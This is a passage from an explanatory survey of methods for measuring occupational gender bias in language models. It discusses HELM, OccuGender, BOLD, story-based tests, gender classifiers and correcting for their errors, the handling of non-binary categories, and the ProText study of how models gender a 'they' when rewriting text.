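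The score also doesn't show which gender a profession is associated with. A profession with one male word and three female words gets 0.25 as well, so a model with mostly male mathematicians and mostly female nurses has the same average as one with mostly men in both jobs. HELM's second measure helps distinguish them by applying the same formula to all the gendered words in the outputs, whether or not a profession appears. If all these words come from texts about the two jobs, with equal numbers from each, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 0.25.

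Small counts push the score up. If a profession appears with only one gendered word, it gets the maximum score of 0.5, whichever word it is. With four gendered words, a model equally likely to use male and female words would still score 0.19 on average. A long list of professions makes this worse, since many of them will be rare. The list also includes gendered titles such as "actress" and "policeman", as well as "teenager", which is not a profession.

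HELM's documentation warns that such counts are brittle, citing linguistic marking, the habit of stating someone's gender when it is unexpected. If writers say "male nurse" for a man but just "nurse" for a woman, "male" will appear next to "nurse" because people assume nurses are women.

HELM's definition has the advantage of covering the kind of text people ordinarily request. But its score counts a correct "he" in a summary of an article about a male minister the same way as a gender the model added without support from the source. The score is therefore a rough indicator of what readers see, and weak evidence about which gender the model uses when none is given.

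### OccuGender and the effect of the job title

In *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, Yuen Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of the job title from that of the sentence around it. Their test, OccuGender, uses word probabilities, as the GPT-3 test did, but averages them over 50 prompts. The final version of the paper, published in 2025, includes results for newer models.

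Suppose a researcher tests nurses with "The nurse cried because" and mechanics with "The mechanic drove because". The mechanics would probably come out as more male, but part of the difference could come from "cried" and "drove". In the language of causal inference, the choice of sentence is confounded with the choice of job. OccuGender puts every job into every prompt, so differences between the sentences affect all jobs equally. The formula is:

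P(gender | do(job)) ≈ (1/50) × Σ P(gender | job, prompt)

"do(job)" means that the researcher sets the job directly and changes nothing else. "Causal" here refers to the effect of a word in the prompt on the model's output, not to why the model learned the association or how the output affects readers.

Chen and colleagues set out five requirements for a sound test. Researchers should choose the prompts independently of the stereotypes, and should use objective data instead of people's opinions to decide which jobs count as male or female. The model should have few possible answers. The test should cover both explicit and implicit bias, and it should allow for non-binary people. Chen and colleagues designed OccuGender around these requirements, and in their comparison with six older tests, it is the only one that meets all five.

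Predicting gender from the job better meets the requirement of few possible answers, because there are only a handful of common pronouns. A model can express the same occupation in many ways, such as "He was a soldier" or "He served in the military". Kirk and colleagues used open answers, and their extraction program lost a tenth or more of the sentences. But they needed open answers to find that women had a narrower range of jobs.

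OccuGender uses 20 of the occupations with the highest share of women in 2021 US statistics and 20 of those with the highest share of men. Half of the prompts are explicit, such as one that tells the model to picture someone in the job and give that person's gender in one word. The other half are implicit, such as one in which the model continues an account of meeting someone in the job, where the next word could be "He", "She" or "They".

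The test adds up the probabilities of all the answers in each category. If an answer consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The test then rescales the three totals so that they sum to 100%. If "He" has a probability of 30%, "She" 10% and "They" 2%, the result is 71% male, 24% female and 5% "diverse". The "diverse" category combines non-binary answers with answers that leave the gender open, so a high percentage could mean that the model describes people as non-binary or just that it doesn't specify their gender.

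The table gives the average results for Meta's Llama models and those of the French company Mistral. "Instruct" marks the versions with post-training.

| Model | Women in female-dominated jobs (explicit / implicit) | Men in male-dominated jobs (explicit / implicit) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 54% / 59% | 74% / 90% |
| Llama-2-7B-Instruct | 74% / 61% | 91% / 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54% / 55% | 84% / 87% |
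| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 85% / 86% | 96% / 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 83% / 65% | 97% / 87% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 86% / 81% | 86% / 89% |

All six models followed the stereotype on average, and more strongly for men's jobs than for women's in nearly every comparison. Most of these results are less extreme than the real labour market, where women made up 89% of workers in the women's jobs and men made up 94% in the men's jobs. Chen and colleagues deliberately don't define what an unbiased model would do.

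They also report that instruction tuning amplifies bias, because it tended to raise women's share of female-dominated jobs. That rise alone could be a general shift towards women, like the one Gadhia and colleagues found in OLMo 3. The gap in women's share between female-dominated and male-dominated jobs is better evidence, and by that measure the link between gender and job did become stronger, at least in Llama-3-8B. In that model's explicit answers, women's share was 54% in female-dominated jobs and 15% in male-dominated ones, a gap of 40 points before rounding. In the Instruct version, the gap was 85 points. On the implicit prompts, it grew from 47 to 74 points, even though women's share rose in both groups.

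The explicit and implicit results often differ by 10 points or more. In early trials, Chen and colleagues noticed that models tended to link the active voice, as in "gave me suggestions", with men. They acknowledge that results can vary strongly from prompt to prompt. Averaging over 50 prompts reduces the influence of any one prompt, but the average still depends on which 50 they chose.

OccuGender is also limited because it covers only jobs held overwhelmingly by men or by women, so it can't show what a model does with the many jobs in between. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3 overstated women's share in all but the most male-dominated of the occupations they studied, including some in which most real workers are men. A test restricted to the two extremes would probably miss that pattern.

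## Building an open-ended test: prompts and the labelling of gender

OccuGender's results depend on which 50 sentences its designers wrote. BOLD, a collection of prompts that Dhamala and colleagues published in 2021, takes its openings from Wikipedia instead. They also devised measures to label the gender of each text, compared the labels with people's judgements and reported the counts, so readers can inspect each stage of the test.

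BOLD has 23,679 prompts about profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. Of these, 10,195 are about professions, in 18 groups such as nursing, theatre and metalworking.

### Prompts from Wikipedia

To make the profession prompts, Dhamala and colleagues searched the pages in Wikipedia's lists of occupations for sentences that name the occupation within the first eight words. From each, they kept the first five words and the occupation's name, which gave prompts such as "A flight nurse is a registered" and "An animator is an artist who". The model then finishes the sentence.

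Earlier researchers mostly wrote their prompts themselves or paid online workers to do it, and the 2019 study by Sheng and colleagues used only 60. Dhamala and colleagues argued that a handpicked prompt can bring out the bias its author had in mind and miss others, so the result may not show how biased a model is with more natural prompts. Wikipedia's text, by contrast, comes from many authors who weren't trying to provoke a language model.

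Each prompt also comes with its original ending, so researchers can label the human and model sentences in the same way and compare them. But Dhamala and colleagues warn against treating Wikipedia as a fair baseline, because its writers are a demographically skewed group.

A disadvantage of encyclopedia sentences is that they often define an occupation instead of describing a person who does it. "An animator is an artist who" leads naturally to a phrase like "creates moving images", with no "he" or "she". Some prompts, such as one that begins "One of the pioneers of security engineering", don't even name a worker.

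### Three measures of a text's gender

The simplest of BOLD's three measures counts words from a list of nine male words (he, him, his, himself, man, men, he's, boy, boys) and a list of their nine female equivalents. It labels a text male if it has more male than female words, female if it has more female than male words, and neutral if it has no words from either list.

These lists don't include words like "father" or "actress". The other two measures can detect such words because they use a word embedding and the direction from "he" to "she" that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. Each word w in the text gets a score for how closely it points in that direction, g:

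b = (w · g) / (|w| × |g|)

The score is close to 1 for strongly female words, close to −1 for strongly male words and close to 0 for neutral ones. In an ordinary embedding, "nurse" would itself score as female, so texts about nurses would look female whoever they described. Dhamala and colleagues therefore used an embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had altered to remove such associations.

Most words in any text are neutral, so a plain average of the scores would nearly always be close to 0. Gender-Max avoids this by using only the most strongly gendered word. Gender-Wavg is an average that gives strongly gendered words more weight:

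Gender-Max = the b that is furthest from 0

Gender-Wavg = Σ sgn(b) × b² / Σ |b|

Here sgn(b) is 1 if b is positive and −1 if it is negative. On both measures, a text counts as female if it scores 0.25 or above, male if it scores −0.25 or below, and neutral in between. Dhamala and colleagues chose this threshold by trying the measures on a few texts whose gender they already knew.

Take the sentence "The plumber called her father", and suppose that "her" scores 0.45, "father" scores −0.50 and the other words score 0.

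| Measure | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | one female word ("her"), no male words | Female |
| Gender-Max | "father" is furthest from 0, at −0.50 | Male |
| Gender-Wavg | (0.45² − 0.50²) / (0.45 + 0.50) = −0.05 | Neutral |

The three measures give three different labels to a sentence that most readers would take to be about a woman. This is an extreme case, but texts often mention relatives or colleagues of another gender.

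Gender-Wavg also depends on text length. Suppose "she" scores 0.5 and every other word is 0.02 away from 0. A text of 20 words then scores about 0.3 and counts as female, while a text of 40 words scores about 0.2 and counts as neutral.

### The comparison with human readers

Dhamala and colleagues had online workers label 1,020 of the profession texts as male, female or neutral. At least three workers read each text, and the majority decided its label. "XYZ" replaced the occupation in each text so that workers could not guess the gender from the job.

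The correlation with the readers' labels was .91 for Gender-Max, .92 for Gender-Wavg and .88 for the word count, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Gender-Max gave the same label as the readers for 91% of the texts, Gender-Wavg for 89% and the word count for 85%. The word count's errors were mostly gendered texts labelled neutral, and readers saw a gender in 40% of the texts it labelled neutral. Gender-Max tended to make the opposite error, and gave a gender to 23% of the texts that readers considered neutral.

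These figures are less reassuring than they look because the sample was unlike the rest of the data. The published accuracy figures imply that readers considered only about 22% of the sample neutral, whereas Gender-Max labelled more than 93% of all the profession texts neutral. We therefore don't know how often Gender-Max gives a gender to an ordinary neutral text. Even a very low rate would matter. For science and technology, it found only ten female texts among 4,153 Wikipedia sentences, and it would find that many if it mislabelled just 0.25% of the neutral sentences as female.

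The readers also judged whether the text as a whole was male or female, which can differ from the gender of the person with the job. In their instructions, one example of a female text describes a collection of needlework by women in 16th-century England, and one of a male text mentions musicians who played "for the king and his guests". The high correlations therefore show that the measures detect gendered content, but are weaker evidence that they identify the gender of a nurse or an engineer.

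### What BOLD found about professions

Dhamala and colleagues tested GPT-2, BERT (which fills in missing words, and which they adapted to write sentences) and CTRL, which they ran in three styles. All three models are now of historical interest only. Together with the Wikipedia originals, this gave about 60,000 texts. Gender-Max labelled just 6.57% of them male or female, including 9.1% of the GPT-2 texts and 4.3% of the Wikipedia texts.

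| Group | Texts per source | Wikipedia (male / female) | GPT-2 (male / female) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 3,009 | 145 / 101 | 338 / 156 |
| Science and technology | 4,153 | 66 / 10 | 146 / 19 |
| Industry and manufacturing | 1,699 | 29 / 36 | 102 / 45 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 1,173 | 11 / 31 | 43 / 68 |

In science and technology, GPT-2 wrote more than twice as many male texts as Wikipedia contained and nearly twice as many female ones. Women's share of the gendered texts was 12% for GPT-2 and 13% for Wikipedia, and there were too few female texts to distinguish these figures. Dhamala and colleagues concluded that most of the models were more biased than Wikipedia, but this group provides little support for that.

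In industry and manufacturing, women's share was 55% in Wikipedia and 31% in GPT-2's texts. But the majority gender in Wikipedia's texts depends on the measure. Gender-Max found 29 male and 36 female texts, while the word count found 23 male and 17 female.

### Why averaging the ratios misleads

To compare the models overall, Dhamala and colleagues divided the number of male texts by the number of female texts in each group and averaged the four ratios. For Wikipedia, the ratios are 1.43, 6.60, 0.80 and 0.35, which average 2.29. This seems to mean that a typical group in Wikipedia has more than twice as many male texts as female ones.

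But they could equally have divided the female texts by the male texts. Wikipedia's ratios would then be 0.70, 0.15, 1.24 and 2.82, with an average of 1.23, which seems to mean that the typical group has more female texts. The same counts lead to opposite conclusions because a ratio can rise above 1 without limit but can only fall as far as 0. Whichever gender is in the numerator, the groups where it dominates have the most influence on the average.

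Taking logarithms first, as the GPT-3 test did, solves this problem. Averaging the logarithms of the four ratios and converting the result back gives the geometric mean:

| Source | Average of male-to-female ratios | Average of female-to-male ratios | Geometric mean, male to female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.29 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| BERT | 1.25 | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 | 3.18 | 0.65 | 2.2 |

GPT-2 still leans more male than Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's own lean is much smaller than 2.29 suggested. BERT's male lean disappears entirely.

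The geometric mean shares a weakness with GPT-3's average log-ratio, in that a group that leans female can cancel out one that leans male. It also gives each group equal weight, so Wikipedia's 42 gendered healthcare texts count as much as its 246 in arts and entertainment. Adding up the texts from all four groups gives 1.4 male texts per female text for Wikipedia and 2.2 for GPT-2. These ratios are fairly close to the geometric means, but the two measures could differ more in other data.

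### Asking for a story or a biography

At GPT-2's overall rate, a researcher would have to generate about 1,100 sentences to get 100 that could be labelled with a gender, discarding more than 90% of them. Researchers who test chat assistants can instead ask directly for a text about a person.

Mickel and colleagues used two prompts for each of 63 occupations, one for a persona (a profile of an invented person) and one for a description in the style of a biography. They could assign a gender to 80.5% of the texts by GPT-3.5, 94.3% of those by GPT-4o-mini and 98.2% of those by Llama 3.1. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, a story test of ten models, Chen and colleagues went further by asking for the main character's full name, which makes it hard to avoid choosing a gender.

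Asking for a story is far more efficient, but it is a narrower request. If someone asks a chatbot how to become an engineer, or asks for a safety notice for a building site, the answer may mention engineers without giving any of them a gender. A story test shows which gender a model gives a person it has to invent, but not how often it brings gender into texts like these. A model could do badly on the test while rarely mentioning gender anywhere else.

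The details in a story prompt can also affect how often the model writes about a woman. Gadhia and colleagues asked for narratives of up to 300 words that covered the person's skills, background, hopes, daily life and difficulties. Some of their prompts said that the person had attended university, and the rest said that the person had not. Saying that the person had attended doubled the odds that the model would write about a woman. For a job where women were half of the characters who hadn't attended, this would make them 67% of those who had. A prompt that doesn't mention education might give a result anywhere in between, depending on how often the model writes as if the person had attended university.

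Larger changes to the task can matter more than the choice of model. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared several ways of prompting GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Google models from the same period. The models' choice of pronouns followed US employment figures most closely when they completed sentences, and the results were more balanced when they suggested names for people in the same kinds of jobs. The models are old, but the finding is a reason not to compare one model's score on a story test with another's on a completion test.

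Some researchers still write sentence openings by hand. *Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto et al., 2025) used openings such as "they are a kitchen helper and they are" for 436 English job titles and a larger set in Italian. These are gender-specified prompts, because the pronoun gives the gender. Two people labelled 4,500 of the texts and found that the model sometimes takes the job title for something other than a person, which can happen in any completion test. In one example, a "mixed crop and animal producer" is "a diversified farm", so a classifier would have no gender to identify.

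BOLD is still used, though not always to test for bias about professions. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) and *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) both use only its race and gender prompts. The gender prompts are all about actors, because Dhamala and colleagues did not want differences between professions to affect the comparison. Results from these prompts therefore can't show whether a model links nursing with women or engineering with men.

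### Names, pronouns or a language model

BOLD's measures use all the words in a text, so a mention of a plumber's father can cause them to mislabel the plumber's gender. Later studies try to identify the gender of the main character, using different methods.

| Gender classifier | Study | Reported accuracy | What the labels were compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Chen and colleagues | 98.77% | 3,000 stories that the researchers labelled by hand |
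| Pronouns and titles | Mickel and colleagues | over 99.6% | The gender specified in the prompt |
| Language model as judge | Gadhia and colleagues | 90.5% | The gender specified in the prompt |

Chen and colleagues labelled gender by name because their stories, which averaged almost 1,400 words, often had several characters, and a program can't easily match each "she" to a character. Some stories were also in the first person, and "I" doesn't show the narrator's gender. The program extracts the character's name and looks up how often women and men have it. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) describes a name classifier of this kind, which combines 36 datasets from more than 150 countries and gives more weight to those that seem more reliable.

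The output is a probability, which Chen and colleagues turned into a label unless it was between 49% and 51%. This rule would label every character with a particular name as a woman if 52% of people with that name are women. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) criticises this practice because it produces systematic errors instead of random ones. It also argues that researchers can't know the error rate for real people without asking them. The second objection applies less to fictional characters, whose gender a reader can usually find in the story. The first objection could be serious if a model often uses a particular ambiguous name. If it named most of its plumbers Jordan, one wrong entry in a name list could change the result for the whole profession.

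Names from some parts of the world are much harder to classify by gender. According to *The Legibility Gap* (2026), a common name tool recognises about 90% of names from Western groups such as Italian and German, but only about 10% of Chinese, Korean and Thai names. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested tools on 10,000 Chinese given names in the Latin alphabet, which women and men often share. Genderize.io, a name database, labelled 79% of them and chose the more common gender for 70% of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 8% but chose the more common gender for 85% of those. The two tools did equally well on the 735 names that both labelled, so Haiku's higher accuracy came from labelling only the easier names.

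The 98.77% that Chen and colleagues report applies to English-language stories with the names their ten models generated. It might be much lower for stories set in Shanghai.

Mickel and colleagues count pronouns, titles such as "Mrs" and "Mr", and the words "female" and "male". If the female words outnumber the male ones, they label the text as about a woman, and they have an additional rule for non-binary people. This works well for biographies, which usually discuss only one person. When they tried it on texts whose subject's gender was specified, the method labelled over 99.6% correctly, mislabelled fewer than one in 10,000 and left the rest undecided.

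Specifying the gender in the prompt probably made the texts easier to label. Fewer than 0.4% of those texts were undecided, compared with 19.5% of GPT-3.5's texts when the prompt left the gender open. Mickel and colleagues dropped the undecided texts. Suppose women made up 60% of GPT-3.5's labelled texts for some job. Their true share could be anywhere from 48%, if all the dropped texts were about men, to 68%, if all were about women. For Llama 3.1, which had only 1.8% undecided, the same calculation gives a range of 59% to 61%. Many of the dropped texts may not indicate a gender, in which case leaving them out is reasonable.

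Pipal and colleagues show that dropping cases can bias a result even when every remaining label is correct, if the dropped cases differ from the others. In their clearest example, Haiku classified voters' race from their names and more often failed to label older Black voters. Partly because of this, a real age gap of 4.3 years between White and Black voters appeared to be about 10 years. In a story test, the same could happen if a model wrote about women mostly in the third person and about men mostly in the first person, because the pronoun count would then drop many more of the men.

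Gadhia and colleagues chose a language model as their judge because counting pronouns would have missed the 15.9% of their gender-specified stories that were in the first person without gendered pronouns. The judge, a small Google model called Flan-T5, uses any clue in the text to label the person with the job as male, female or of unstated gender. It picks the label to which it assigns the highest probability.

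The judge's label matched the gender in the prompt for 90.5% of the stories. The judge labelled 4.0% "none" and gave the other gender for 5.5%. Some of these mismatches may be errors by the model that wrote the story. If a model was prompted to write about a female carpenter and wrote about a man, a correct label would count as a mismatch. Hand-labelling some of the stories, as Chen and colleagues did, would separate the judge's errors from the writing model's.

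Hand-labelling also involves judgement. When a model wrote that a woman "aspires to be a foreman", Casula and colleagues counted this as a mistake about gender because the female form is "forewoman". Other readers might accept "foreman" as the usual name of the job.

### How labelling errors change the result

The effect of a 5% error rate depends on how rare women are in the profession. Suppose a model writes 2,000 stories about plumbers, 100 of them about women, so that women's true share is 5%. The classifier labels 5% of the women as men and 5% of the men as women. It finds 95 of the women but also counts 95 of the 1,900 men as women. The total is 190, or 9.5%, which is almost twice the true share, and half of the people labelled as women are men.

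In general, if a is the probability that the classifier recognises a woman and c the probability that it recognises a man, then

measured share = a × true share + (1 − c) × (1 − true share)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses this formula for language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The measured share is too high when the true share is low and too low when the true share is high. When error rates are equal for both genders, the errors pull every profession's measured share towards 50%, which makes a model look less stereotyped than it is.

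Labelling errors shrink the measured difference between professions more if the researcher reports odds. Suppose women make up 5% of a model's plumbers and 95% of its librarians. If 5% of each gender is mislabelled, the measured shares are 9.5% and 90.5%, so the gap falls only from 90 to 81 points. But the true odds that a librarian is a woman are 361 times the odds for a plumber, while the measured odds are only 91 times as high.

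If the name classifier's error rate of 1.23% were the same for women and men, it would turn a true share of 5% into a measured share of 6.1%. The language-model judge mislabelled about 5.7% of the stories to which it assigned a gender, which under the same assumption would turn 5% into about 10%. The pronoun count makes too few errors to matter much, but the texts it leaves undecided may affect the measured share.

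Researchers can correct for the errors if they know how common they are. The correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, turns the formula around:

corrected share = (measured share + c − 1) / (a + c − 1)

For the plumbers, this is (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), which gives the true 5%. In practice, a researcher has to estimate a and c by labelling some stories by hand, which adds uncertainty. With 100 hand-labelled stories about women and 100 about men, the plumber result would be 5% plus or minus nearly 5 percentage points, using the approximation Lee and colleagues start from. Labelling 1,000 stories about men would reduce the margin to about 2 points, but labelling 1,000 about women would barely change it, because when women are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many men the classifier mislabels as women. Lee and colleagues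 therefore recommend labelling a small trial batch first and using it to decide how to divide the rest of the labelling.

This correction assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate in every profession. A language-model judge's error rate may vary, because the story reveals the profession and the judge may have the same associations as the model under test. Suppose a model writes stories about plumbers and nurses. In each profession, 10% of the stories contain no clue to the person's gender, and the rest are split evenly between women and men. If the judge labels the unclear plumbers as men and the unclear nurses as women, women's measured share will be 45% for plumbers and 55% for nurses, a 10-point gap that comes entirely from the judge.

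Gadhia and colleagues report one error rate for all 15 occupations together, so the judge could still be less accurate for some occupations than for others. They tell the judge to answer "none" when a story doesn't state the gender, which should help, but checking whether it follows that instruction as reliably for carpenters as for artists would require hand-labelled stories for each occupation.

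## Why the tests use two genders, and what that leaves out

Gadhia and colleagues left out the stories that their judge labelled neither "male" nor "female". A story about a non-binary carpenter, someone who is neither simply a man nor simply a woman, would have been either left out or labelled "male" or "female". Most profession-gender tests treat such characters similarly, so their scores measure only the balance between women and men.

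Research on bias in language technology usually treats gender as binary. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) examined 176 papers in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*. The methods allowed only for women and men in 94% of the 126 papers they gathered in 2020, and in 82% of a further 50 from 2020 and 2021. Nine of those 50 papers recognised more than two genders in principle, but more than half of the nine ran into difficulties in practice, such as having few non-binary people in their data. About half of the 176 papers never explained what they meant by gender. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reviewed 304 papers and also found that most treat gender as binary.

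### The reasons for two categories

Researchers often rely on labour statistics, which report two gender categories. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) used US figures to choose 20 jobs in which women held at least 88% of positions, 20 in which they held at most 3.3%, and 20 with a nearly even split. Because the figures give no share for non-binary workers, researchers can count the non-binary characters a model writes but can't compare that count with the workforce. OccuGender also takes its jobs from such statistics, but it has a third answer category because Chen and colleagues set no distribution for a model to match.

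Another reason is that English marks gender mainly through "he" and "she", which a program can find easily. AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender related language* (2024) describes a study that, like earlier work, kept only sentences with forms of these two pronouns. But English speakers also use "they" for one person, and some people use neopronouns such as "ze" or "fae". *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions singular "they" and the Swedish pronoun "hen" as developments that researchers need to build into their datasets. In a 2020 study of published papers, which Devinney and colleagues summarise, Cao and Daumé found that researchers rarely considered any pronouns besides "he" and "she", and usually failed to distinguish a person's gender from the gender of the words.

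Some common measures also need exactly two groups. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, told models to fill in a blank with "he" or "she" in sentences about, for example, the most empathetic person the speaker had ever seen. For each descriptive word they then calculated

score = P(she | word) / P(he | word)

where 1 means balance. A third group has no place in this ratio, and the prompt rules out a third answer anyway. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, quotes an earlier warning by Bamman and colleagues about this kind of design. If researchers start from the assumption that "female" and "male" are the relevant categories, their analysis becomes "a house of mirrors" that can only confirm it.

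The mathematics doesn't force this choice. HELM's score, the distance from equal shares, extends to any number of groups:

distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

Here p is a group's share of the characters, q is its share in the reference distribution, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose a model makes 60% of its plumbers men, 38% women and 2% non-binary, and the reference shares are 50%, 49% and 1%. The distance is ½ × (10 + 11 + 1), or 11 percentage points. The reference share for non-binary people, 1% in this example, is the difficult one to choose.

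Researchers can also argue that non-binary characters are too rare in the output for statistics. In *Neutrality Bites*, a study of stories about talking animals, only two of 23,800 stories used "they" for a single character. Two cases are too few to analyze how models describe such characters, but the sample is large enough to estimate precisely how often they appear. Even if both characters were non-binary, the rate would very probably be below 0.04%. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) surveyed non-binary people about the harms of English language technology and count erasure among those harms, so on their view the rarity is itself a finding. Researchers who want to study the descriptions can ask for non-binary characters in the prompt and generate as many as they need.

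The last reason is comparability. Devinney and colleagues quote Dayanık and Padó, who assumed two genders in a 2021 paper "to be compatible with existing datasets" and added that they were not rejecting non-binary gender. Devinney and colleagues reply that the assumption is a rejection whatever the motive, and that each paper that follows the convention makes it harder for the next to depart from it. Researchers can use more than two categories without losing comparability, because they can merge or drop categories in a four-label test to compare it with an older two-label test, but they can't recover the missing categories from the older test.

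### Gender, pronouns and names

A character's gender usually matches the pronoun in the text and the gender that the name suggests, and many tests treat the three as the same thing. Of the 176 papers that Devinney and colleagues examined, 52 used pronouns to identify gender, 46 used lists of gendered words and 29 used first names, with some using more than one of these.

A person's title, pronouns and gender don't always match. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), a collection of texts for testing how models handle gender, includes one in which the writer remembers a favourite teacher, Miss Wren, and refers to the teacher as "they". A classifier based on titles would label Miss Wren a woman, while one based on "he" and "she" would leave the text without a label. If a writer described a plumber as non-binary and referred to the plumber as "he", a pronoun count would record a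 man.

Tests that infer gender from names are the least able to detect a third category. The name classifier in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* would have counted a non-binary character with almost any name as a woman or a man. A pronoun count correctly includes transgender women among the women and transgender men among the men, but it can't show whether a model ever writes about transgender people.

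Larson asks researchers to state what they mean by gender and how they assigned it, and to use gender as a variable only if the research question requires it. Much of the argument concerns real people, who have their own view of their gender and may object to a researcher's label, which invented characters can't do. But Larson also argues that readers can't judge a study's results or repeat it unless they know what "female" refers to, and this applies to fiction too. For example, "The model gave 21% of its plumbers a woman's name" is more exact than "21% of its plumbers were women", and a name classifier directly supports only the first.

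### Whether a binary test repeats the erasure

Dev and colleagues argue that treating gender as binary can perpetuate "the cyclical erasure of non-binary gender identities". They trace the problem to biases in models and datasets, which they say stem from society's failure to recognise non-binary people.

A profession-gender test could become part of such a cycle. Suppose a model has learned from text with few non-binary people and writes about almost none. If the test drops or mislabels the few who appear, its score doesn't show how rare they are, and the developers have no number to improve. The model's stories then add to the text that later models learn from. Devinney and colleagues argue more generally that a system built on the two-gender model "is guaranteed to exclude vulnerable populations from its reasoning".

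The best defense of a limited test is that it can still find a real asymmetry, including one that a focus on neutral language would hide. *Neutrality Bites* gave six models the start of a story about an animal whose gender was not specified. An earlier survey by the same researchers had given people an almost identical prompt. The table shows three of the models, with the last column calculated from the other columns.

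| | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of the gendered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

Mistral Medium wrote only nine feminine characters in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. The two-way comparison in the last column shows this male default. If fairness were judged by neutral language instead, Mistral Medium would rate well above GPT-5.1.

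The last column alone would also mislead because OLMo 3 looks much like the people there, although it gave its animals a gender far less often. The study could detect both patterns because it counted the neutral stories before setting them aside. That count would also be useful in tests about professions, although the percentages themselves don't show how the models assign gender to plumbers, because "it" is an easy way to avoid gender in animal stories.

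A binary test can therefore support a claim about women and men, but not the broader claim that a model has no gender bias. The erasure argument is strongest against that broader claim. If a model wrote a million stories about plumbers and made half of them women and half men, it would get a perfect score on most tests even though none of the plumbers were non-binary.

### What a third category requires

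Adding a label for "they" doesn't solve the problem, because the word has several uses. In "The plumber packed up their tools and went home", the writer may not know the plumber's gender, may be leaving it out on purpose, or may be writing about a non-binary person. OccuGender's "diverse" category combines these cases.

A long story offers more clues about a character's gender than one sentence does. The text may state that the character is non-binary, or another character may ask which pronoun to use. The use of "they" for a named character throughout a story is weaker evidence. Some cases will remain undecided, since an author can write about a non-binary person without saying so. A researcher would need separate labels for characters the text identifies as non-binary, characters called "they" without explanation, and characters with no pronoun.

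Models often seem to treat "they" as something other than one particular person. In *Job Unfair*, Casula and colleagues had nine models complete English sentences about a worker who was "he", "she" or "they". The models took the job title for something other than a person in 5.6% of the "they" texts and in no more than 1% of the others. They mentioned personal details such as marriage and children in 9% of the "they" texts, compared with 21% of the "he" texts and 23% of the "she" texts. For several models, the words most distinctive of the "they" texts included "industry", "team" and "business". Casula and colleagues suggest that models associate gender-neutral wording with formal and corporate writing. Many of the "they" texts would therefore be poor evidence of how a model depicts non-binary people, even though many non-binary people use that pronoun.

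The second requirement is a reference share. Equal shares for three groups would make a third of all plumbers non-binary, far more than in any plausible workforce. Figures for the transgender population don't provide this share either. Larson cites a report of 1.4 million transgender people in the United States, but many transgender people are women or men, and not all non-binary people call themselves transgender.

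When the reference share is small, a test also needs many stories. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* uses 75 per profession. If the reference share were 1%, a model that matched it exactly would still write no non-binary characters in 47% of the professions. The model's 7,950 stories would include about 80 such characters, which is enough to judge the model as a whole but too few to tell whether it makes artists non-binary more often than plumbers.

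### ProText and the rewriting of "they"

A model can also lose a user's gender-neutral description. To test this, Kotek and colleagues had 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States write 640 short texts, such as emails and messages, averaging 66 words. Each text is about one person, identified by a name, an occupation, a title such as "Mrs" or a family word such as "husband", and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. Two models then rewrote every text once as journalism and once as humour.

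The study distinguishes two errors. Gendering means introducing a "he" or "she" that the original text didn't have. Misgendering means changing the gender given in the original. Using "they" or avoiding pronouns in a rewrite never counts as an error. Kotek and colleagues add that this rule would need to change for texts about people who have said they want "he" or "she", since calling them "they" can also be misgendering.

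The models were the April 2025 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. When the original used "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong in fewer than 5% of cases. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered one, and their choices followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. A social worker whose gender the writer hadn't mentioned became "the nice lady". For people in jobs without a strong stereotype, such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she".

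Titles and family words led to the most errors, and occupations to the fewest. Part of this difference probably comes from the scoring. When one writer referred to a Mrs Thompson as "they", GPT-4o changed it to "she", which the study counts as an error even though "Mrs" normally indicates a woman. "Nurse" and "doctor" don't state a gender, so the errors with occupations are clearer evidence of stereotyping.

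The models sometimes took a singular "they" for a plural. One writer wrote of a roofer that "They came pretty quickly", and Gemini referred to the roofer as "These guys". The same ambiguity makes it difficult for a program to label stories. In a story about a plumber and a couple with a leaking pipe, for example, "they" could refer to the plumber or to the couple.

In a few rewrites, the models removed a gender that the writer had given. A male florist and a male hairdresser became "they", which the rules allow. But Kotek and colleagues saw this only when the person's gender went against the job's stereotype or the job had no strong stereotype. If this pattern is common, neutral language would hide the gender of male hairdressers but not of female ones, and a test that accepts every "they" as harmless would miss this.

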